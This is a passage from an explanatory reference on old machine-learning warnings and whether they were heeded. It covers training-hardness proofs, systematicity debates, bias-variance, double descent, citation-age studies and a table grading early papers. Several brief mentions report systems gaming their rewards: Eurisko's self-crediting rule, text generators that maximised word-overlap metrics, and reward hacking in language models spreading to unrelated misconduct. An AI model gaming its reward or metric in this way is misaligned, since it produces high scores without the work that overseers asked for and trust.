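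Deep networks were hard to train, but mostly for other reasons, such as the vanishing gradients that Hochreiter had analysed. As late as 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues found that a plain network with 56 layers had a higher training error than one with 20. Adding connections that skip layers solved the problem.

### Proofs that training is hard

Stephen Judd proved in the late 1980s that a basic problem in training is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a given network has weights that get every example in a given set right. A method that always solved it in reasonable time (technically, polynomial time) could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The problem is still hard even if the network has to get only two thirds of the examples right.

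Judd designed his networks for the proof, which left open whether simpler ones were easier to train. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1988 that training can be hard even with three units. Their network has two hidden units that each switch on when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold, and in the main case the output unit switches on only if both hidden units do.

The proof converts a known hard puzzle into a training set. Given a list of groups, the puzzle is to colour every member red or blue so that no group is all one colour. Blum and Rivest assigned one input to each member. The network must output "no" when a single input is on, and "yes" when all the inputs are off or when the only inputs on are those for the members of one group.

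When only one input is on, at least one hidden unit has to be off. The member for that input is red if the first unit is off and blue otherwise. Because the first unit is on when all inputs are off, its threshold is zero or below, and every red member has a weight below that threshold. If a whole group were red, its weights would also sum to less than the threshold, so the first unit would be off and the network would wrongly output "no". The same argument applies to blue, so any weights that fit the examples solve the puzzle.

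Nobody has found a fault in these theorems. They show that no fast method can train every such network on every set of examples, unless fast methods exist for all other NP-complete problems. They don't show that photographs or sentences resemble the hard examples constructed for the proofs. They also fix the size of the network in advance, and Blum and Rivest pointed out that switching to a more powerful network can make training easier.

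Practitioners later did that. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, and standard networks still learned them all. In 2018 several groups proved that gradient descent reaches zero training loss if the network is wide enough, though their proofs required widths far larger than any in use. The work of Judd, Blum and Rivest is still a valid warning against looking for a perfect training algorithm, but some readers took it as a forecast that large networks could not be trained, and that forecast was wrong.

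### Minsky and Papert on scaling

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on networks with one layer of adjustable weights. To compute parity, for instance, such a network needs a unit connected to every input. The proofs did not cover networks that also train their hidden layers, so in the expanded 1988 edition Minsky and Papert argued against those networks by saying that backpropagation was still a form of hill climbing and that success on toy problems was little evidence that it would work on large ones.

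One of those toy problems shows why the doubt was reasonable. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a network with two hidden units to detect whether a row of six bits reads the same in both directions. Training took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. The weights on the three mirrored pairs of bits settled in the ratio 1:2:4, so mismatches in different pairs can't cancel each other. If the weights kept doubling, a row of 40 bits would require some weights to be about half a million (2¹⁹) times as large as others.

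Neither Minsky and Papert nor anyone else had a theorem about how larger networks would behave on ordinary tasks, and the answer came from experiments. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the test loss of language models falls along a smooth curve as the model, the data and the computing power grow, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Minsky and Papert were right about the kind of problem they had studied, since parity among many inputs is still very hard to learn by gradient descent without intermediate results. But they wrongly expected most useful problems to be like it.

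### Systematic generalisation

A related dispute from 1988 is still open. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this systematicity. A mind that builds sentences from symbols according to rules has it automatically. A neural network might learn one sentence without the other, so they argued that a network could guarantee systematicity only by implementing a symbol system.

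Fodor and Pylyshyn reported no experiment, but the psychologist Gary Marcus reported one ten years later. He trained networks to copy binary numbers, showing them only even ones, which end in 0. People who see a few such examples readily copy 1111 as 1111, but the networks tended to answer 1110.

The delta rule explains this failure, because it never changes a weight whose input is 0, and the last input was 0 in every training example. The last output unit had learned always to output 0, and nothing the other output units learned about copying could change its weights. Marcus concluded that networks of this kind generalise within the range of their training examples but not to feature values outside it. His paper demonstrates the failure in those networks, explains its mechanism and states when to expect it, so it reaches level 5. It is less clear how far the conclusion extends to networks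 with other designs.

Later experiments gave the critics good evidence. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into actions. The networks saw "jump" only by itself in training, and then correctly translated about 1% of the commands that combined it with other words. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but correctly named the child when given the parent only 33% of the time. In June 2025 researchers at Apple found that leading reasoning models failed completely on a disc-moving puzzle once it had enough discs, even with the solution procedure in the prompt. Critics of that study replied that some of the answers were longer than the models could write.

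There is also strong evidence on the other side. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had a language model break Lake and Baroni's commands into simpler ones. With 14 worked examples in its prompt, the model correctly handled at least 99% of commands longer than those in the examples. In 2023 Lake and Baroni themselves showed that a standard network could match people at combining newly learned words after practising on many small artificial languages. It still failed on sequences longer than those it had practised. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, working in ordinary language, solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models have since worked on open research problems. It is hard to see how a system could do this without combining familiar ideas in new ways.

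Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is still not quite settled. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described parts of language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it, no matter what the word is. That is close to an operation on a variable, which Marcus said networks would need. Defenders of the 1988 paper can say that the network has learned to implement symbols, as the paper allowed, though opponents can say that nobody built the symbols in. The warning now looks wrong as a prediction that networks trained on examples would remain unable to reason systematically, but the reversed questions about celebrities still support the claim that the networks' design doesn't guarantee such reasoning.

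### Bias and variance

Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat made the most influential statistical argument against flexible networks in 1992. They imagined training the same network many times on different samples of data. Let f(x) be the correct value for some input x, let g(x) be what one trained network predicts, and let ḡ(x) be the average prediction over all the samples. Then

average of (g(x) − f(x))² = (ḡ(x) − f(x))² + average of (g(x) − ḡ(x))².

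The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the networks' average prediction is from the correct value. The second is the variance, which measures how much their predictions differ from one another. If the correct value is 10 and three networks predict 7, 9 and 11, the average prediction is 9. The squared bias is 1 and the variance is 8/3, which add up to the mean squared error of 11/3.

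This formula is an identity, so it always holds, but it does not require one term to rise when the other falls. Geman and colleagues inferred that tradeoff from older statistical methods and from experiments with small networks. They argued that a network flexible enough to have low bias would have high variance unless it had impractically many training examples, so designers would have to build most of what mattered into the network.

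Textbooks showed test error following a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters, falling while the model is too simple and rising once it begins to fit noise. A standard 2001 textbook, quoted by Belkin and colleagues, warned that a model with zero training error will typically generalise poorly.

Pattern recognition had its own version of this warning, based on a theorem published by Thomas Cover in 1965. If a linear classifier has at least as many features as training examples, it can fit any labels, even random ones. With half as many features as examples, it can still fit half of all possible labellings. One teacher, who writes on the pattern recognition website 37 Steps, used this result for 25 years to warn hundreds of students against having more features than examples, but later withdrew the warning. The theorem was correct, but it treats all labellings as equally likely, whereas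 in real problems similar objects tend to belong to the same class.

Some researchers rejected parameter counting long before deep learning. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) quotes David MacKay's 1995 remark that Bayesian statisticians commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points. In 1998 Peter Bartlett proved that a network's error can be bounded using the size of its weights instead of their number. Wilson calls the bias-variance "trade-off" a misnomer because a model can have low bias and low variance together. For instance, a polynomial with many terms can have both if training penalises the higher powers more heavily, so that it uses them only when they are needed to fit the data.

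Measurements on deep networks have mostly contradicted Geman and colleagues. Brady Neal and colleagues found in 2018 that variance can fall as networks become wider. In 2020 Zitong Yang and colleagues found that it first rises and then falls, while bias keeps falling. The 1992 argument was right, however, that a more flexible model, with less knowledge built in, needs more data. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues showed in 2020 that an image model with little built-in knowledge of images could beat more specialised designs, but only after training on very large collections, the largest of which had about 300 million images, more than anyone could have trained on in 1992.

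### Error that peaks and falls again

While textbooks taught the U-shaped error curve, a few physicists and pattern recognition researchers were publishing curves that went down, up and down again. Belkin and colleagues later named this pattern double descent and suggested reasons why nobody had noticed it earlier. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) replied that earlier researchers had noticed it.

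The early papers studied linear classifiers trained by least squares. With more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Of these, the pseudo-inverse, or minimum-norm, solution has the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent starting from zero weights reaches the same solution.

According to Loog and colleagues, F. Vallet and colleagues demonstrated double descent in 1989 in experiments on artificial data, varying the number of examples while keeping the number of features fixed. A companion paper, *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning* (Vallet, Cailton and Refregier, 1989), linked the overfitting to the spread of the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, which measure how much the data vary in each direction. It proposed two remedies, one of them a two-layer network.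 In 1990 Manfred Opper and colleagues proved, for certain settings with very many features, that the solution improves as soon as the number of examples moves away from the number of features in either direction.

Skurichina and Duin (1999), in *Regularisation of Linear Classifiers by Adding Redundant Features*, described the whole curve in words. As the training set grows, the error falls to a minimum, rises to a peak where the number of examples equals the number of features, and falls again. Adding useless noisy features lowered the peak. Duin (2000), in *Classifiers in almost empty spaces*, argued that reliable classifiers are possible with very few examples. Loog and colleagues credit this paper with the first curves on real data that closely resemble those of Belkin and colleagues.

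A single training example is enough to show where the peak comes from. Suppose the label is y and the model has one feature, with value x. The only weight that fits is y/x, so if x is near zero, any noise in y produces an enormous weight. With p features, the minimum-norm solution spreads the noise across all of them, dividing it by the length of the whole feature vector. If the features are independent standard Gaussians (bell-shaped random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1) and p is greater than 2, the noise adds an average error of 1/(p − 2) times its variance. That multiplier is 1 for three features and 0.1 for twelve. With one or two features, the average error is infinite.

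Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the corresponding formula for large samples. Let γ be the number of features divided by the number of examples, σ² the variance of the noise and r² the strength of the signal, meaning the sum of the squared true weights. The excess error, beyond the noise that no model can predict, is

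σ²γ/(1 − γ) if γ < 1, and r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1.

With σ² = r² = 1, this gives:

| Features per example (γ) | Error from fitted noise | Error from missed signal | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.09 | 10.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.05 |

More data can therefore increase a model's error. A model with 100 features has an excess error of about 1.05 when trained on 20 examples and 9.1 when trained on 90.

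The table also shows that a second descent does not necessarily produce a good model. A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of r², which is 1 here. When the noise is as strong as the signal, every model past the peak does worse. When the signal is stronger than the noise, large models can beat the zero prediction, but in this setting the lowest error still occurs before the peak.

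The second descent goes lower than the first only if the extra features bring new information. In *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) analysed a case in which 100 features each carry a little of the signal and the model uses a random selection of them. They took 40 examples, a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04, and their formula gives a total error, noise included, of 1.04 with no features, 1.72 with 20 and about 26 with 38. Past the peak, the error falls to 1.57 with 60 features and 0.67 with all 100, which is lower than at any point before the peak. If someone already knows which features matter most and adds those first, the best model has no more features than examples, as textbooks taught.

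### What the later work added

By 2000, the early papers had described double descent in linear classifiers, explained it and proposed several remedies, so as a group they reach level 5. The 2018 paper by Belkin and colleagues cited related work on neural networks, including a 1997 paper by Siegfried Bös and Opper, but none of the papers by Vallet, Duin or Opper's 1990 group.

Loog and colleagues acknowledged that Belkin and colleagues had gone significantly further, by showing double descent in two-layer neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees). Belkin and colleagues trained networks on 4,000 handwritten digits in ten classes. The error peaked at about 40,000 weights, one for each combination of example and class, which corresponds to a hidden layer of only about 50 units. Vallet, Skurichina and Duin had treated the peak as a defect to remove, but Belkin and colleagues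 argued that the region beyond it explains why very large networks work, and that the best models there usually beat the best small ones. The journal printed their response, *REPLY TO LOOG ET AL* (2020), subtitled "Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon".

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) challenged the extension to forests in *A U-turn on Double Descent*. They repeated the experiment and noticed that its horizontal axis, the number of parameters, changes meaning at the peak. Up to the peak, the number grows because a single tree gets more leaves. A tree can't have more leaves than examples, so after the peak the number grows because the model averages more trees. Either change alone gives a curve with no second descent. They could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier.

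Curth and colleagues made a similar argument about linear regression. Once there are more features than examples, the minimum-norm solution in effect fits only as many weights as there are examples, and further features only improve the combinations of features that those weights apply to. When they measured complexity by the number of parameters the model effectively uses on new inputs, the error curve folded back into a U. The textbook curve therefore holds for these methods, but only with a measure of complexity that most textbook readers would not have used. The result doesn't directly cover neural networks.

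The old peak may also not closely match the one in neural networks. In linear regression, error peaks when the number of examples equals the number of inputs, whereas in a neural network it peaks when the number of examples is close to the number of parameters, which is usually far larger than the number of inputs. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) argues that researchers often conflate these two inherently different peaks. On that view, the papers from 1989 to 2000 fully anticipated the peak in linear regression but anticipated the one in neural networks only by analogy.

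### How much double descent matters in practice

Most developers will never see the peak. Hastie and colleagues showed that, in their basic setting, a well-chosen penalty on large weights removes the peak and does better than the minimum-norm solution at every ratio of features to examples. Stopping training when test error stops improving has a similar effect. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues demonstrated double descent in modern image networks in 2019, and the effect was clearest when they deliberately mislabelled some of the training images.

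In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out that double descent generally does not appear in the large studies of how language and image models improve with size. They think researchers should use it as an edge case for testing broad theories, rather than treat it as a problem that needs its own solution. But they credit it with prompting a useful re-examination of memorisation and the bias–variance argument.

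Many of the largest models also fall on the side of the peak where models have too few parameters to fit their training data perfectly. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a perfect fit to ImageNet, with its million or so images in 1,000 classes, could take about a billion weights, more than many image networks of the time had. They thought the U-shaped curve was the better guide in such cases. Language models trained on thousands of tokens per parameter have even fewer parameters relative to their data. The success of these models refutes the forecast that large networks would be impossible to train, but it is weaker evidence against the older advice to match the size of a model to the amount of data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind updated that advice for language models, recommending that developers increase training data in proportion to the number of parameters.

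## Why the papers were overlooked

The early papers on double descent were published in English and covered the same subject as the 2018 work that cited none of them, so difficulty finding them explains at most part of the neglect. Several other causes are plausible, with evidence ranging from counts covering hundreds of thousands of papers to a few examples.

### Failures that were hard to find in print

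Some failures were overlooked because no paper described them. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers in evolutionary computation tended to see a program that didn't do what they intended as a frustrating distraction. Surprise is also a personal experience, which doesn't suit the objective style of a scientific paper, so most of the stories spread by word of mouth. The pneumonia project's papers of 1995 and 1997 likewise left out the asthma rule.

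Leaving such failures out made some sense while the systems were small. When Sims's creatures fell over instead of walking, he could fix the simulation and no one was hurt, and few people write papers about problems like that. But the evidence that low stakes caused the neglect is only circumstantial. Peer-reviewed work focused on reward hacking seems to have begun around 2022, when companies were starting to train language models by reinforcement learning, but much else about the field had also changed by then.

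Before the web, researchers usually had to find old papers in a library. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2014 study in which Alex Verstak and colleagues examined citations from 1990 to 2013. The share of citations going to papers at least ten years old rose steadily in seven of nine fields. In computer science, it rose from about 20% in 1990 to 28%. Verstak and colleagues credited online access and services such as Google Scholar. If they were right, print publication did make old work harder to find in the 1990s, but this obstacle was disappearing just as deep learning took off.

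There is less evidence that papers were overlooked because of their language. Hochreiter's thesis was in German, but English readers could learn about vanishing gradients from the 1994 paper by Bengio and colleagues. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2018) mentions the Group Method of Data Handling, a way of building multilayer networks out of polynomials. Soviet researchers studied it extensively from the late 1960s, but Bertsekas knew of nobody who had applied it to the kind of decision problems found in reinforcement learning. Its inventor, Alexey Ivakhnenko, published a survey of it in an English-language journal in 1971, so language can't be the whole explanation.

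### Two names for the same thing

A researcher who searches for "adversarial examples" will not find a paper on "network inversion". Control theory and reinforcement learning differ so much in vocabulary that Bertsekas provides a dictionary, which includes these entries:

| Reinforcement learning | Optimal control |
|---|---|
| Agent | Controller or decision maker |
| Environment | System |
| Reward | Cost, with the sign reversed |
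| State abstraction | Aggregation |
| Learning | Solving a dynamic programming problem without a model |

Reinforcement learning maximises rewards and optimal control minimises costs, so even their equations look different. *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (2019) calls their modelling frameworks "polar opposites", though it adds that the two fields are converging on the same solution methods. Bertsekas also thinks the exchange of ideas between them has been enormously beneficial. Different terms evidently don't stop people who know that the other field exists, but do more harm to people who don't know there is anything to look for.

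### Communities that do not cite each other

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) measured the separation between two present-day communities. One builds the reward models used to train language models, and the other builds evaluation metrics, which score machine-written text, such as translations, to show whether a system is improving. Reward models and metrics both read a text and return a number for its quality.

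Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers and roughly 10,000 citations per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, then sorted the cited papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts. Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to papers with keywords like "reward" or "policy". These keywords are crude, so the exact shares mean little, but the pattern was stable from year to year.

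The metrics community had already encountered reward hacking. In the 2010s, researchers trained text generators to maximise the number of words their output shared with a human-written reference, and got clumsy text with high scores. Metrics that compared meaning instead of words reduced the problem considerably. According to Gehrmann, the 2022 InstructGPT paper refers to none of this research on training text generators.

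A larger gap separated machine learning from educational testing. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in American schools and workplaces, researchers spent about a decade trying to define a fair test. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) points out that this is identical to "equality of opportunity", a criterion Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced to machine learning in 2016. The paper also finds machine learning equivalents for several other criteria from the 1970s.

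### A field full of newcomers

The best-measured cause is the field's growth, though researchers disagree about what the measurements mean. When a field grows fast, most of its researchers are new and most of its papers are recent.

Singh and colleagues examined 71,568 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, and calculated how old each cited paper was when it was cited. About 62% were from the previous five years, and only about 17% were more than ten years old. The share of citations going to papers at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% in 2021.

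The decline is smaller than it looks, because reference lists grew by about 42% over the same seven years. For every 30 old papers an author cited in 2014, an author in 2021 cited about 25. Since there were also far more authors, old papers as a whole may well have received more citations than before, even though they made up a smaller share of what people read.

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, asked whether language processing was unusual. They collected about 300,000 papers in 15 subfields that researchers had posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2013 and 2022. The table gives the average age of references, in years, for six of the subfields:

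| Subfield | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (general) | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Language processing | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Partial differential equations | 14.9 | 17.2 |

Averaged over the four AI subfields, the age of cited references fell from above 12 years to below 7. Much of that drop comes from general AI, where the age was 17.6 years in 2013 but 12.2 by 2014. The 2013 figure is probably high because a long-running AI conference uploaded its proceedings going back to 1985 that year, and these old papers, with their even older references, may have counted as new. Nguyen and Eger list 1,383 general AI papers for 2013 but only 663 for 2014. Without that subfield, the average falls from 10.5 years to 6.6, still a drop of more than a third.

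Nguyen and Eger think that citing newer papers is a natural response to the pace of the work rather than a bias. The number of papers in the four AI subfields increased from about 3,000 in 2013 to 37,626 in 2022, and new methods quickly replaced old ones.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, disagree that growth in the number of papers was directly responsible for the decline in citations of older work. They sampled 1% of the papers in each of 20 fields, from 1980 to 2023, using a database of about 240 million. The average age of references had fallen from its peak by 12.8% in language processing and 5.5% in machine learning, and many other fields had also begun to cite less old work. The decline remained after they adjusted for growth by dividing the average age by the logarithm of the number of papers.

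That adjustment can't support the conclusion. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 while the average age of its references stays at ten years. The logarithm of the paper count rises by a third, so the adjusted age falls by a quarter, although nobody's reading has changed. A decline in the adjusted age may therefore still be due to growth.

Wahle and colleagues found that in computer science, the number of papers and the age of references rose together between 2000 and 2010, with a correlation of 0.62. In the following decade, the correlation was −0.54. Growth in the number of papers therefore does not always make references younger, and something else must have changed around 2010. Deep learning is the obvious candidate, since it made many older methods obsolete.

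To settle the matter, Nguyen and Eger call for a statistical model of how old references would be if growth were the only influence. In the simplest such model, authors cite at random from their field's earlier papers. If output has always grown by a factor of g each year, the average reference is g/(g − 1) years old. Submissions to the main ACL conferences on language processing rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, or about 20% a year, which gives an average age of 1.2/0.2 = 6 years. The measured average for 2022 was 6.2 years, so growth could account for nearly all of it.

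However, language-processing papers on arXiv grew by about 47% a year, which gives an expected age of only about 3 years. By that standard, authors cited older work than they would have by chance. Growth was probably slower in earlier decades, which would raise both expected ages. A fair test would need yearly counts of all papers in several fields that grew at different rates.

Even then, it would measure age rather than neglect. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that only experts can judge whether an author has left out relevant old work. Specialists could list the important omissions in a random sample of papers from 2005, 2015 and 2025, but none of the three studies asked them to.

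Company funding may have contributed a little to the neglect of older papers. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Papers with industry funding cited newer work than unfunded papers and were more likely to cite other industry-funded papers. But companies funded only about 10% of the papers published between 2018 and 2022, and they may prefer fast-moving topics, which could explain the newer citations.

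Language models may now be counteracting the neglect of older papers. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared the citations that six models chose with those chosen by people. For five of the models, the tendency to cite older papers was strongest where the text contrasted its claims with earlier work. In those passages, Gemini 2.0 Flash cited papers about three years older than those people chose.

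### Sleeping beauties

In 2004 the Dutch information scientist Anthony van Raan called papers that go unnoticed for years and then suddenly attract attention "sleeping beauties". His 2015 study, *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, looked for papers published from 1980 onwards that averaged no more than one citation a year for ten years, then at least five a year for the next ten. In engineering and computer science, 1,155,532 papers met the first condition, and 367 of those, about 1 in 3,100, also met the second.

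The count depends heavily on the cut-offs. In physics, 389 papers qualified, but only 41 would have if the second condition had been ten citations a year. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided cut-offs by giving every paper a score, the beauty coefficient. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to those in its peak year, and measured how far the actual record fell below the line. If cₜ is the number of citations at age t, ℓₜ is the height of the line and the peak comes at age m, the coefficient is

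B = the sum, from t = 0 to t = m, of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ).

Dividing by the year's citations makes a gap count for less if people were already citing the paper. The denominator is never less than 1, which prevents division by zero. Here is an invented paper that peaks at age five:

| Age | Citations | Line | Gap | Gap ÷ max(1, citations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
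| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's coefficient is 12. It would be 0 if yearly citations had risen in a straight line from publication to their peak. Ke and colleagues date a paper's awakening to the year when its yearly citation count is furthest from that line, which here is three years after publication.

The scores of 22 million papers ranged continuously from slightly below zero to 11,600, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and the rest. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) notes that listing the sleeping beauties still requires choosing a threshold.

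About 80% of the thousand highest-scoring papers received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. This is the strongest general evidence that boundaries between fields delay recognition. But a paper can have few citations even when many people use its method. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data with many variables, has a score of 3,978 and an awakening date of 2002. By then, statisticians had been using the method for decades, usually without citing him.

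Other evidence points to timing. The highest-scoring physics papers fell into a few topics, and papers on the same topic had very similar citation histories. Ke and colleagues infer that work on a premature topic can fail to attract interest even when its authors are famous. One example is Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics, whose citations began to rise sharply in 1994. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) connects such cases with the biologist Gunther Stent's 1972 idea of premature discovery. *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (2019) lists the time a discipline needs to mature among the recognised causes, alongside conservatism and errors of judgement.

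The beauty coefficient has a serious limitation for studying neglected warnings, because it can only find papers that eventually drew attention. A paper cited once, at age two, and never again scores 0.5, however important its contents. If a later team rediscovers the finding without learning of the paper, the score stays at 0.5.

### Whether earlier reading would have helped

Reading the old papers sooner might have achieved little if their topics were premature. Wahle and colleagues observe that some ideas become testable only when new data or methods arrive, and mention the LSTM, which gained prominence only once computers could make practical use of it. Bertsekas similarly sees no fundamentally new ideas in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, and attributes its success to a skilful mix of known ideas and great computing power. If the methods became practical only with faster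 computers, many of their failures would also have appeared only then. Someone reading the simulations by Ellis and Lambon Ralph in 2000 could learn why a network loses plasticity, but had no large network in which the loss would matter.

This argument is much stronger for papers that only describe a failure than for those that also contain a remedy. Van Hasselt published double Q-learning in 2010, but DeepMind's Atari agents did not use it until 2015, when his team added it and raised the agents' scores. The Atari researchers already had a system large enough to benefit, so reading his 2010 paper could have saved them about two years.

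Gehrmann tested directly whether an overlooked tool still worked. A recent benchmark asks reward models which of two translations people preferred. Its creators found that models struggled with the harder cases and called for "more sophisticated mechanisms", but they had not tried any translation metric. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, on the same cases:

| Translation | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
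|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |

The old metric was the best or nearly the best for translations out of English, at a tiny fraction of the size, but it was the worst for translations into English. A reader of the metrics literature would have found a useful but incomplete solution.

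The research on fair tests is a harder case, because the researchers themselves thought it had failed. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants from one group would succeed in a job, compared with 30 of 100 from another. In both groups, a test passes 80% of those who would succeed and 20% of those who would not. This satisfies Cole's criterion. But 48 of the 56 people who pass in the first group would succeed (86%), compared with 24 of the 38 who pass in the second (63%). The test therefore violates another criterion from 1973, which Robert Linn described, that people who pass should be equally likely to succeed in every group.

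Testing researchers knew about such conflicts by 1971, and their work on mathematical definitions of fairness largely stopped after 1976. In 2001, Cole wrote that there had been "no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness." Machine learning researchers had the same argument in 2016, over software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They could have learned from the older papers at the outset that choosing a criterion is a decision about values, as several testing researchers had concluded in the 1970s, although the papers could not have resolved the argument.

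The old field did leave one practical tool, which test designers still use to find biased questions. They compare people from different groups who have the same overall ability, and check whether one group does worse on a particular question. In 2018, Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no equivalent for the input features of a machine learning model.

Wider reading can also mislead researchers, because the old literature contained bad advice along with the good. Someone who read it thoroughly in 2010 would have read that large networks get stuck in local minima and overfit their data, and might have decided not to build one. If Baird's warning about divergence had deterred DeepMind's Atari team, they would not have built an agent that worked.

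## How often the old warnings were right

Whether the old papers would have helped a reader in 2010 depends on how many of their warnings were right. Most of the available evidence covers only how many of today's failures somebody had warned about, and the two proportions can differ widely.

### Precision and recall

Researchers who evaluate search engines keep such questions apart with a two-by-two table. Here is one for old warnings, with invented numbers:

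| | The failure later appeared | The failure did not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody had warned of it | 30 | 120 |
| Nobody had warned of it | 20 | No way to count |

Precision is the share of warnings that came true, which is the hit rate proper. Here it is 30 of 150, or 20%. Recall is the share of failures that had a warning, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Anyone who started from the 50 failures would be impressed by how many the old literature had covered, but anyone who had acted on every warning would have wasted the effort four times out of five. (The table assumes one warning per failure. Where a failure has several, a study should count warnings for precision and failures for recall.)

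People who look for anticipations nearly always start from a known failure and search for earlier papers about it. This search misses every warning about a failure that never happened. In the example, it would find the same 30 hits whether there were 3 false alarms or 3,000, so precision could be 91% or 1%.

Searching backward from modern failures to old papers can give an estimate of recall, the share of failures that the papers anticipated, but only if the failures were chosen without regard to those papers. Double descent and catastrophic forgetting come up in discussions of precursors partly because people have already found precursors for them, so a list full of such cases makes the estimate too high. An incomplete search makes it too low, as it would have for double descent before Loog and colleagues listed the early papers.

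At least one modern failure does seem to lack an old warning, namely the spread of reward hacking to unrelated misconduct.

### The cases scored

The table grades the main cases on the five-level scale. The grades were assigned for this reference, and no second grader has checked them. The cases are not a random sample, since most are known today because the failure they described reappeared.

| Early work | Level | Neglected? | Remedy offered | What was missing |
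|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko's self-crediting rule, 1983 | 2 | Unclear | Yes | The rule's text and a record of the run |
| Sims's falling creatures, 1994 | 3 | Probably, outside its own field | A repair for that case | A general explanation |
| The circling bicycle and the shaping theorem, 1998–1999 | 5 | No | Yes, with a proof | Rewards that are wrong from the start |
| Network inversion and false digits, 1989–1995 | 5 | Probably | Partial | Errors very close to real images |
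| Evasion of spam filters, 2004–2006 | 5 | Partly | Yes | Changes too small to see |
| The tank story | 2 | No | None | A system that anyone can identify |
| The pneumonia papers, 1995–1997 | 1 | Unclear | Proposed new data | The asthma rule |
| Pomerleau's road follower, 1992 | 5 | Unclear | Yes | Evidence from other tasks |
| Blocking and the delta rule, 1972–1981 | 4 | Unclear | None | Which cues a deep network finds easy |
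| Clark and Thornton on recoding, 1997 | 5 | Unclear | In outline | That long training can find such rules |
| Doyle's optimal controller, 1978 | 5 | No | Yes | Controllers that learn |
| Rohrs's adaptive controllers, 1982–1985 | 5 | No | Mostly from others | Agreement on the cause |
| Jakobi's noisy simulations, 1995–1997 | 5 | No | Yes | Simulators that are themselves learned |
| Overestimation in Q-learning, 1993 | 5 | Partly, until 2015 | Yes | The size of the bias in deep networks |
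| Baird's diverging values, 1995 | 5 | No | Yes | How rarely deep agents diverge |
| Catastrophic forgetting, 1989–1995 | 5 | No | Several | The effect of spare capacity |
| Loss of plasticity, 2000 | 4 | Yes | None established | Collapse after thousands of tasks |
| Vanishing gradients, 1991–1994 | 5 | No, apart from the thesis | Partial | The LSTM, which came in 1997 |
| The double descent peak, 1989–2000 | 5 | Yes | Several | Evidence from large neural networks |

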